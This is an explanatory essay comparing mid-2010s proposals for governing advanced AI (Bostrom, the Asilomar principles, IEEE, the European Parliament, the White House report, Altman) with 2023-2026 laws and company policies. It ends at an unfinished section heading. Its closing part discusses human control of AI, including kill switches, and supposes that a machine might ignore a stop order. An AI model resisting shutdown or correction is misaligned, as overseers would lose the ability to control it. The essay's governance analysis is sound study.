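# Mid-2010s proposals for governing more intelligent machines, compared with each other and with later law

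## What the proposals were and what their authors expected of machines

Between 2014 and early 2017, researchers, companies, professional bodies and parliaments published proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds machines to do what people do by thinking. Some authors had existing products in mind, such as self-driving cars, while others wrote about machines not yet built that might one day match or exceed human ability. Thirteen of these proposals, the *early documents*, record what their authors wanted done before the machines arrived. None was a law, although parliamentarians wrote two of them. The *later rules*, meaning the laws, codes and company safety policies of 2023 to 2026, address many of the same issues, and some carry penalties.

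Writers of the period had several names for very capable machines. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. *Superintelligence*, a term popularised by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, is AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields, and excluded the chess computer Deep Blue because it was smart only at chess. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and later ran the AI company OpenAI, preferred *superhuman machine intelligence* (SMI). *Recursive self-improvement* is AI improving the design of AI, so that each version speeds up development of the next. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend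 and value, and *corrigibility* is a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown without resisting.

Some of the legal vocabulary is newer. *Soft law* covers principles, codes and standards that are not themselves legally enforceable. A *review board* is a panel of experts that oversees a research project and can object to it. *Electronic personality*, suggested by the European Parliament, is a legal status under which an autonomous robot would itself owe compensation for harm. In the 2020s, lawmakers and companies added the term *frontier developer* for a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own cutoff. They also added two ways to decide when stricter duties begin. A *capability threshold* is a tested level of ability, and a *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

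### Why the proposals came when they did

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the subject a full-length argument. He described the speed of a machine's improvement as the effort that goes into improving it, which he called optimisation power, divided by its recalcitrance, or resistance to further improvement. If recalcitrance stays low around the human level and the machine itself begins to supply the effort, the speed of improvement climbs steeply, and people may have little time to correct a mistake. He therefore insisted that researchers learn to control such a machine before anyone builds it.

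The book's short proposal on governance, the *common good principle*, is that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so solely for everyone's benefit and in line with ethical ideals that many people share. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to the book, summarises Bostrom's reasons for not asking for more. Early collaboration has the advantage that nobody yet knows who will gain most, but few people at that stage think the project important enough to negotiate over, so a statement of principle was perhaps all that was feasible then. In the same guide, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on recalcitrance being low. A reader who expects slow, laborious progress near the human level therefore has less reason to accept them.

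The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought together people who were building AI with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The notice of the *AI conference* (2015) gives the aim as finding research directions that would maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. The organisers admitted no journalists, and participants could not share a speaker's words without permission. The programme also covered subjects other than superintelligence. Bostrom's group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, reported that he spoke on safety research for superintelligence and that Michael Osborne presented work on automation and employment.

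The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed within a week. Galef announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). The signatories recommended more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial, and summarized the goal by saying that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". They attached a list of research topics ranging from economics and law to computer security. The letter makes no forecast, does not call for regulation and does not mention superintelligence.

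That modesty helps to explain who signed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reported over 70 signatures from scientists and safety researchers on the first day, and the total later passed 8,000. The signatories included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of extinction for years, and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who thought such fears misplaced. All three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, also signed. The letter is thus good evidence that the field accepted safety as a research subject, but not that it agreed on the danger. Funding also came quickly. Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that Elon Musk had given the institute $10 million for a global research programme.

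In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go has far too many positions for a computer to search them all, and many specialists had expected computers to need another decade to beat the best players. The match changed the tone of public discussion. That June, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, opened an essay by contrasting AI's promise with "unsettling headlines" about computers beating people at games, including Go. Eponymous Pickle's *Cooperation of Humans and AI* (2016) reproduced the passage.

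Ten of the thirteen early documents appeared between the spring of 2016 and February 2017. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol drew attention to this work, but some of it was already under way. One of the ten, a law-review article, had been online as a draft since May 2015. The European Parliament's resolution has the procedure number 2015/2103, so its members had opened the file before the match. Stanford University had set up its standing study of AI in 2014.

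### Rules for the machine and rules for its makers

The authors had two earlier models to choose from. In a 1942 story, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out Three Laws of Robotics for robots themselves to follow: a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. In later fiction he added a "zeroth" law, which takes priority over all three and forbids harm to humanity as a whole. The second model came from a workshop held in September 2010 by two British research councils, led by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The resulting *Principles of Robotics* treat robots as tools and human beings as the responsible agents. Under these principles, designers should not make robots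 solely or primarily to kill or harm people, should build them to be safe and secure, and should not exploit vulnerable users by provoking an emotional attachment. People should always be able to tell a robot from a human being and to find out who is legally responsible for it.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman wanted the first superhuman machine intelligence to have Asimov's zeroth law among its operating rules. He conceded that nobody knew how to implement the law and called for research to solve that problem. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) also said that Asimov's laws could not be converted into machine code. It concluded that they must instead apply to designers, producers and operators, whom a court could hold responsible.

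### The thirteen documents

The authors differed greatly in standing, as did the people they hoped to persuade. Altman wrote a blog post addressed to the US government and all other governments. In it he thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The lawyer Matthew Scherer wrote a law-review article, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He posted a draft in May 2015, but most people cite the 2016 version (Scherer 2016).

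Japan was the first government to raise the matter with other governments. The Japan Times (2016) reported that Sanae Takaichi, the communications minister, presented eight principles to the ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) industrial countries on 29 April and that they generally supported her call for further discussion. It is less clear how binding the rules were meant to be. Two weeks earlier, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* had described international rules with which developers "will have to comply". The paper that the ministers received, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, proposes only that they begin discussing a guideline for researchers to take into account. Either the ministry softened its plan or the newspaper had overstated it. When Tsuchiya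 (2018) presented the later draft at a United Nations forum, the wording was "non-binding soft law".

Nadella's essay appeared in Slate, an online magazine, and ASU News' *In the news* (2016) presented it as a framework for relations between people and AI. In *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*, Boyle counted six "musts" for AI and four for human beings. Although he headed a software company, Nadella wrote that the tech industry "should not dictate the values and virtues of this future" (quoted in MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence*). Within three months of the essay, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, and IBM had founded the Partnership on AI, whose members agree to a shared list of tenets.

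The largest drafting effort was by IEEE, the world's biggest association of technical professionals. More than one hundred experts contributed to its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which IEEE issued as a draft for public comment and intended partly as a basis for technical standards. A few weeks later the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where participants voted on the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The last of the 23 principles restates Bostrom's common good principle almost word for word and adds that no single state or organisation should be the beneficiary.

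| Date | Document | Author | Form | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Common good principle | Nick Bostrom | One sentence in a book | Anyone who might develop superintelligence |
| January 2015 | Open letter on research priorities | Future of Life Institute | Open letter with a research agenda | AI researchers |
| Early 2015 | *Machine intelligence, part 2* | Altman | Blog post | The US and all other governments |
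| April 2016 | Eight principles for AI research and development | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | One-page paper for a ministerial meeting | G7 governments and, through them, developers |
| Spring 2016 (draft May 2015) | *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* | Scherer | Law-review article | Lawmakers, chiefly in the US |
| June 2016 | *The Partnership of the Future* | Satya Nadella | Magazine essay | The AI industry and the public |
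| September 2016 | *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* | Study panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study | Expert report | The public, industry, governments and researchers |
| September 2016 | Tenets | Partnership on AI | Membership commitments | The member organisations |
| October 2016 | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* | US National Science and Technology Council | White House report | US federal agencies |
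| October 2016 | *Robotics and artificial intelligence* | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Parliamentary committee report | The UK government |
| December 2016 | *Ethically Aligned Design*, version 1 | IEEE | Draft for public comment | Technologists |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Future of Life Institute and conference participants | 23 principles, open for signature | Researchers, developers and funders |
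| February 2017 (draft May 2016) | *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* | European Parliament | Resolution | European Commission |

The institute's website now shows October 2015 for the letter and August 2017 for the Asilomar principles. Both dates are too late. Galef's announcement shows that the letter is older, and according to CSER (2017), the principles had been agreed and signed by 31 January of that year.

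The European Parliament's text has the most formal standing of the thirteen. Members acted under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which only lets Parliament ask the European Commission for a legislative proposal. The Commission may decline if it gives its reasons.

### What the authors expected, and when

The authors' expected dates were closer together than the tone of the debate suggests. Altman thought superhuman machines were "probably still decades away". In a footnote he suggested that readers make their own guess by asking when a computer would have the memory and speed to simulate a human brain, assuming about 100 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses and an average neuron that fires five times a second. Those figures imply 500 trillion synaptic events a second. On the generous assumption that each event took a single arithmetic operation to simulate,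 the fastest supercomputers of 2015 were already many times faster than necessary. A faithful simulation would need far more operations, but nobody knew how many more. The estimate therefore depends less on hardware than on Altman's other variable, algorithms. His impression was that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) had done better than he expected, while unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns in data without labelled examples, lagged behind.

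Bostrom's book gives a wider range of dates. He thought it reasonable to assign a fairly sizeable chance to human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century, with some chance of its coming much sooner or much later, and he thought superintelligence might follow fairly soon afterwards. He drew on a survey he conducted with Vincent Müller, in which the typical respondent gave at least even odds of human-level machines by 2050 and thought superintelligence likely within thirty years after that. Only about a third of those asked replied. At Puerto Rico, according to Pressenza, most of the AI researchers guessed a date before 2060. They had accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI, so their guesses may not represent the opinion of the field.

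Governments were vaguer. Ahead of the G7 meeting, The Nation mentioned experts who expected AI to surpass the human brain by 2045. Takaichi did not adopt that date. In Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Joint Press Conference* (2016), she remarked that "it is said" that AI will some day match human intelligence, then turned to prosperity and international cooperation. Members of the European Parliament accepted that AI could possibly surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but they said so in the recitals, the preamble in which a legislature gives its reasons. Much of the text that follows concerns more familiar machines. The proposed definition of a smart robot requires at least some physical body, and members chose to start with civil liability because of the stage the technology had reached. But they also asked the Commission and the member states to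 stimulate research into long-term risks.

The White House report shared Altman's forecast but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It agreed with the prevailing view among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. It also argued that the government should adopt almost the same near-term measures whether or not those worries were justified, and that the best way to prepare for distant dangers was to practice on existing risks. Altman held that the necessary safeguards did not exist and would take a huge amount of technical research, which he wanted to start at once.

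The two sides therefore disagree about how long preparation will take. If ordinary work on reliable software and sound oversight carries over to superintelligent machines, the White House position is sensible and has no drawback. But if such machines pose problems of their own that take decades to solve, a forecast of "decades" leaves no time to spare. Altman took the second view when he wrote that the research he wanted was almost entirely separate from the work then going on in AI. Neither side could settle the matter by experiment, since superintelligent machines did not exist.

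The drafters at Asilomar tried to avoid the forecasting problem. Their principle 19 notes the lack of consensus and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and principle 21 asks for planning in proportion to the expected impact of a risk. Expected impact is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a small chance of a catastrophe can justify considerable effort. By this reasoning, a government can act without believing in an early date. But people who disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand will disagree by as much about the effort. IEEE also left the date open. Its committee on AGI and superintelligence expected that future systems might change the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions, and warned that engineers may find it difficult to add safety to such systems afterwards.

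Other authors focused on existing or near-term AI. Scherer argued that AI systems already had features that made them difficult for the law to handle, including autonomy and unpredictability, so his case for regulation would stand even if AGI never came. The Stanford panel considered life in a typical North American city in 2030 and saw no imminent threat to humankind. Nadella wrote about people and machines working together on disease, ignorance and poverty. MIT Sloan later reported that Nadella did not believe AGI would arrive soon.

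### The later rules

Most of the comparison is with six sets of later rules. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the European Union had postponed its duties for high-risk systems. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The newest of the six is the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

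| Rule | Whom it binds | Date and status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems in the EU, including providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025, those for high-risk systems from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
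| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | State measure of the 2025–2026 legislative session |
| Company frontier safety policies | The company that writes the policy | Since 2023; voluntary, and each company can revise its own |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, by promise only | Signed 29 September 2026; no legal force |

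## How the documents were drafted and what they agreed on

Nadella, Altman and Scherer each wrote under their own name and didn't need anyone to approve the wording. Most of the other early documents went through surveys, committees, public comment or a vote, which affected the text. The Asilomar principles are short and general. IEEE's draft is well over a hundred pages long and leaves many of its questions open. The European Parliament's resolution contains detailed requests that a sizeable minority of members opposed.

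### The Asilomar survey

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the conference organisers began by reviewing existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiling a long list of views on how to manage it. They reduced this list to a set of principles by looking for overlap and ways to simplify. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the principles substantially.

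The meeting ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 and drew more than 100 people from economics, law, philosophy and AI research, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, a Wikipedia article copied to Kris Yotam's wiki. Small groups went through the list of principles, proposed several new ones, reworded others and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all participants on each version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported.

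A 90% rule makes detailed principles harder to pass. Suppose 95% of participants support any given clause, and a person who objects to one clause is no more likely than anyone else to object to another. A principle with one clause has 95% support and passes. With two clauses, support falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90.3%, and the principle just passes. With three, support falls to about 85.7% and the principle fails, even though each clause would have passed alone.

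The 95% figure and the independence of objections are assumptions, not findings from the conference. The three-clause principle would keep its 95% support and pass if the same 5% of people objected to every clause, but support would fall to 85% if a different 5% objected to each. The rule therefore makes detailed principles hardest to pass when people object to different clauses, which is likely in a group of lawyers, economists and engineers.

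The final text fits the model only in part. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for self-improving systems but doesn't specify any, and principle 5 is that developers should not cut corners on safety standards, with no indication of who should set them. None of the 23 principles contains a number, a deadline or the name of an enforcing body. But principle 8 is fairly specific, requiring an AI system involved in a judicial decision to give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Principle 11 lists human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, and it passed, presumably because hardly anyone objects to any of them. A principle therefore loses support as it gains clauses that somebody might dispute, and length alone has little effect.

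The vote was probably not the only cause of the vagueness. The organisers had been looking for overlap and ways to simplify before anyone voted, and Nadella, who didn't need anyone's agreement, wrote rules that are just as general. The institute's account gives neither the score of each principle nor the wording of the rejected versions, so the effect of the 90% rule can only be inferred. A commentary in Mind Matters (2021) dismissed the principles as a few vague aspirations offered to guide "a top-down control regime".

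Any such percentage also depends on who attends. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center (SSEC), had attended the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, but the organisers did not invite him to Asilomar. In SSEC's *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, he complained that the list lacks a strong principle of openness about the purpose and means of advanced AI systems. He and two co-authors had argued for such a principle in 2016, but none of them was at Asilomar to propose it. They could have submitted a version for the survey, but they could not have secured its adoption by themselves, since eleven objectors in a meeting of 100 people can block a principle.

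People signed the principles after they were drafted, and the signatures did not change the text. Gizmodo reported early on that there were nearly 2,300 endorsements, including 880 from robotics and AI researchers. The foot of the Future of Life Institute's page still lists 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, while the heading gives a later total of 5,720. Kris Yotam's wiki divides that total into 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. The researchers' share fell from about 38% to about 31% as the list grew. The count is good evidence that many people found the principles acceptable, but it doesn't show how many would have signed something stricter.

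### Committees and public comment

IEEE recruited contributors by invitation. Alan Winfield, a specialist in robot ethics, wrote on his blog in December 2016 that he "jumped at the chance" when the organisation asked him to take part. He became co-chair of the committee on general principles, where he knew many of his colleagues but more were new to him. Eight committees each wrote a chapter listing "issues", with "candidate recommendations" for each one.

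IEEE published the draft on 13 December 2016 and took comments until 6 March 2017. It promised to make the comments public by 10 April, and the committees were to consider them at a meeting in Austin, Texas, in June. According to a later IEEE statement, copied in Nexa (2019), the response ran to more than 200 pages. IEEE released a second version for comment in December 2017 and received over 300 pages. By its own count, more than a thousand people took part in writing, editing and reviewing the first final edition.

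This procedure made it easy to add material, because a committee could record a problem without solving it or asking the other committees to agree. The committee on embedding values in machines, for example, noted that values differ between communities, that the norms a system must follow may conflict, and that nobody was sure how to build norms into a computer even after identifying them. The document has 136 pages, including 29 about the members of the executive committee. It is a better guide than the Asilomar list to specialists' worries, but a less reliable one to what they agreed on. The procedure did not include a vote, though IEEE had over 400,000 members at the time.

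The White House also consulted in public for its report on artificial intelligence. In 2016, its Office of Science and Technology Policy held five workshops around the country with partner organisations, according to insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and outside groups sent written submissions. Officials then decided what to include.

### Amendments and votes in the European Parliament

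The European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group in 2015 to draw up civil law rules for robots, according to the Parliament's study for the committee, *European civil law rules in robotics*. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's text and guides it through the votes. Her draft is dated 31 May 2016. Six other committees gave opinions on it, and members proposed amendments to both her text and the opinions. Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, lists 926 amendments for the whole file.

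The committee approved the amended report in January 2017 by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status* (2017). The full Parliament voted on 16 February. The rules require an absolute majority for this kind of initiative, as Future Timeline (2017) pointed out. That means more than half of all members, present or not, which was 376 votes in a chamber of 751 seats.

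Sources give different counts for the vote. The European Parliament's Legislative Observatory, an online record of its procedures, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats those figures. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) both give 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. The press figures date from within a day of the vote, which counts in their favour, but the two outlets may have copied them from the same announcement. The two counts cannot both be right about the same vote, since their totals also differ (609 and 604). On either count, the resolution received more than the required 376 votes, and a little over 76% of the members who voted for or against it were in favour. That share would not have met the threshold used at Asilomar.

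Parltrack's list of recorded votes shows that members of the European Parliament voted on several paragraphs and recitals in parts, so a majority could strike out one clause and keep the rest. At Asilomar, participants judged whole versions, so one unpopular clause could lead to a whole principle being rejected. Delvaux's draft had urged member states to consider a general basic income seriously. The plenary refused, and according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament votes against universal basic income*, it also rejected many of the other controversial proposals. Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

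Much of the detail in the European Parliament's draft survived, although often in weaker form. The draft called for a European agency for robotics and AI, whereas members asked the Commission to consider one, according to the EU Reporter's summary of the adopted resolution. The draft also proposed a register of advanced robots, which the final text limited to specific categories "where relevant and necessary". The final text also asks for a "black box" in advanced robots to record their operations and the logic behind their decisions. A proposal that specific might not have won the support of nine people in ten.

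### What the documents had in common

The table compares six early documents by provision. A dash means that the document has no provision of its own on the subject, though it may mention it in passing.

| Provision | Japan's eight principles | Nadella | White House report | IEEE, version 1 | Asilomar | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | In dangerous work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
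| Human control | Yes | People can undo harm | "Governable" systems | Over weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Raised as a concern | Yes | Designers' responsibility | Liability rules |
| Jobs | – | – | Yes | Yes | As a research question | Yes |
| Weapons | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – (civil uses only) |
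| Racing between developers | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Superintelligence | – | – | Set aside | A separate committee | Yes | In the preamble |
| Named regulator | – | – | Existing agencies | Notes lack of a review body | – | Possible EU agency |

Transparency is the only provision that all six share without qualification. EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes the American version, under which practitioners must make AI systems "open, transparent, and understandable". The six differ much more on who should enforce the rules. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) observes that the administration was not pushing for broad regulation of AI, whereas the European Parliament wanted the Commission to consider a new agency. Only the Asilomar participants adopted a principle against racing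 between developers. Their group also included the most developers, who had reason to know about the pressure to race.

### Counting principles

Several research teams later tried to measure agreement across much larger collections. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 proposals that listed their principles item by item, leaving out technical standards and principles for robots. They chose keywords for ten topics, such as privacy, safety and AGI. To find synonyms, they used word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts are close together. They ranked the words nearest each keyword and kept those that came before the first one with a clearly different meaning. They counted a topic as covered if a proposal used any of the topic's words even once.

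One proposal covered all ten topics. Most had nothing on AGI or superintelligence, and Zeng and colleagues urged later authors to fill that gap. Zeng and colleagues also found that companies mentioned collaboration more than other authors did, and security and privacy less. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic and non-profit bodies. But that finding rests on four government documents, so one or two more could change it. Only three of the thirteen early documents are in the collection: Nadella's rules, the Partnership on AI's tenets and the Asilomar principles. The collection has later versions of the IEEE and Japanese texts.

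Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the content of 84 documents into eleven broad principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (the avoidance of harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity came last with 6. No principle appeared in all 84. Since 88% of the documents date from after 2016, the ranking reflects later company and government guidelines more than the early documents. It also leaves out much of the world, because no African or South American country had issued its own guideline.

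A third count, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020), covers 36 documents. Fairness appeared in all of them and human control of technology in 69%.

High counts can conceal disagreement. The 73 documents that Jobin and colleagues counted under transparency called for the disclosure of quite different things, among them source code, the use of data, a system's limitations and the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

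Keyword searches can also mislead because the same word can mean different things. Zeng and colleagues point out that "race" means competition between developers in the Asilomar principles and ethnicity in a trade union's list. The Asilomar participants treat "self-improvement" as a danger in machines, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence treats it as a professional duty for researchers. Keyword searches also cannot distinguish endorsement from dismissal. The White House's sentence setting superintelligence aside would probably count as coverage of the topic. The European Parliament's recital about AI surpassing human intellect might not count, because it contains none of Zeng and colleagues' starting keywords for that topic. Jobin and colleagues' table of eleven principles has no category for superintelligence, so it omits the dispute that most divided the early authors.

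Nor are the documents independent of one another. The last Asilomar principle, for instance, is largely Bostrom's. A phrase may appear in ten documents because the groups borrowed it from one another, even if it had only one real advocate.

Close reading avoids some of these problems but covers fewer documents. Cath and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the American, British and European reports. They judged that all three dealt adequately with a range of ethical, social and economic topics but that none offered an overall political vision or a long-term strategy, a gap that counting topics would not have revealed.

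### Whether superintelligence belonged in policy

The White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the passage. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that studies how to control superhuman machines. The White House report reached its conclusion after contrasting two futures. In the dystopian one, machines exceed people's ability to understand or control them, and humanity may lose control of its destiny or die out. The report associated this view with science fiction and with recent statements by some influential industry leaders. It attributed the more positive view, in which machines work as helpers, trainers and teammates, to "many researchers".

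The Future of Life Institute reported that many speakers at the public workshops, especially the one on law and governance, had also wanted to put short-term concerns ahead of AGI. It added that some of the problems they raised would matter for AGI too. In SSEC's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard argued that officials had underestimated the technology and so made weak recommendations on openness. The White House report recommends transparency mainly in systems that state and local governments run with federal money, whereas he wanted it for all advanced AI systems so that the public could democratically control their development.

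IEEE's committee on the subject based its argument on capability rather than a forecast. It argued that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as a system pursues more complex objectives, in more fields and with greater autonomy. On this view, there is no sharp line between present-day AI and superintelligence, so a government that postpones the issue has to decide how capable systems must become before it acts. The argument can also support the White House's advice to practise on existing risks, because engineers can practise on a danger that grows gradually. However, the committee's own warning about adding safety afterwards weighs against that advice.

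The Asilomar signatories also disagreed among themselves. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but disliked principle 19, Capability Caution, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that, as a scientist, he opposed all unjustified assumptions, so he could hardly disagree with it. But he read it as implying that superhuman general AI was coming very soon and that people needed to worry about it, which he called a distraction from nearer problems. He was more concerned about job losses and the prospect of a terrorist programming an AI system to kill.

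The principle contains no forecast, so Weld's objection is to its likely effect on readers. The objection holds only if worry about superintelligence takes attention or money away from the problems he ranked higher. That is possible, particularly in a legislature with limited time, but his comment includes no evidence for it. The same list of principles also includes a call for research on jobs, law and security against hacking.

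Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by comparing AI safety to cryptography and complexity theory, where, he said, researchers assume the worst case by default. He argued that people working on AI safety should likewise assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. In his view, nobody will be worse off if the assumption turns out to be wrong.

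That last step is weak because preparing for the worst case is often easier in cryptography, where a longer key can guard against a stronger attacker. Preparing for maximally capable AI could mean delaying useful systems or spending heavily on research that turns out to be unnecessary. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the probabilities that Yampolskiy's rule was meant to bypass. His working assumption is also much stronger than principle 19, which is only a caution against ruling out very capable AI. Weld and Yampolskiy both accepted the principle while holding nearly opposite views about what to do, which is some evidence that 90% support for a principle may reflect little agreement about policy.

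In the European Parliament, members argued over a single recital. Delvaux's draft warned that "within the space of a few decades AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". If people failed to prepare, the recital went on, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps to ensure the survival of the species. Five amendments to the passage appear in European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a file of changes proposed that October:

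- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, wanted to delete the recital.
- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the forecast and the "few decades" but cut everything about control and survival.
- Angel Dzhambazki kept the threat, moved it to "some future point" and asked for close monitoring instead of preparation.
- Notis Marias added that AI might surpass people only "to some degree".
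- Delvaux herself replaced the few decades with "a long-term perspective" and kept the threat.

The adopted recital mentions only a long-term possibility, combining Voss's cut with Delvaux's vaguer date. It is not certain when members settled on this wording. Future Timeline was still quoting the old version in January 2017, probably from the draft. Parltrack lists no separate recorded vote on the recital in the plenary. This suggests that the committee had already changed it, although Parliament does not always record how each member voted.

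Delvaux also proposed deleting her own reference to a "potential for virtually unbounded prosperity", and it does not appear in the final text. Members kept the opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, which the same three liberals had also tried to remove.

With the threat removed, the recital gave lawmakers no reason to act. The European Parliament nevertheless added to its general principles a demand that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times". Members placed this demand beside a warning about emotional attachment to robots and did not connect it with machines that surpass human intellect.

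## Keeping people in control of more capable machines

The European Parliament's demand for human control "at all times" does not define control, and the early documents use the idea in three senses. People can be in control because they decide what to hand over to a machine (delegation), because they can halt it or undo what it has done (stopping), or because its goals give them no reason to restrain it (alignment). A rule that secures one of these may not help secure the others.

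### Delegation, stopping and alignment

Under Principle 16 of the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar list, people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems, and should set the objectives. Nadella similarly wrote, in a passage reproduced in OnMSFT's *Satya Nadella*, that "we need to respect human autonomy" as machines become more autonomous, and gave the example of robots that take over dangerous work such as mining. Altman applied the idea to research with his checkpoint, past which self-improving software would need a person's approval for each new version. In each case people decide before the machine acts, so the decision protects them only as far as they can foresee what the machine will do with the task.

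The European Parliament also wanted controls that work after a machine has started. Under a model licence annexed to its resolution, designers should build in obvious "opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are consistent with reasonable design objectives, so a manufacturer could argue that a switch would spoil the product. A voluntary code for engineers in the same annex calls reversibility a necessary condition of controllability, and describes a robot that can determine which of its actions are reversible and how to reverse them. Digital Trends' *Microsoft CEO's 10 Laws for AI (and humans, too)* reported that Nadella also wanted people to be able to "undo unintended harm". Japan's one-page list includes a principle of controllability but has little room to explain it.

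Being able to stop a machine doesn't mean being able to reverse what it has done. A robot can put back a box it has moved, but nobody can undo the publication of a patient's medical records. A person has to stop actions like that before they happen.

Under Asilomar's principle 10, on alignment, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values" for as long as they operate. The word "assured" sets a high standard, because designers need evidence, not just good intentions, to meet it.

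These forms of control can also conflict. A machine that always obeys a stop order may pursue a terrible goal until somebody gives the order, while one with perfectly aligned goals may have a reason to ignore an order that would hurt the person giving it.

### IEEE's order of defences

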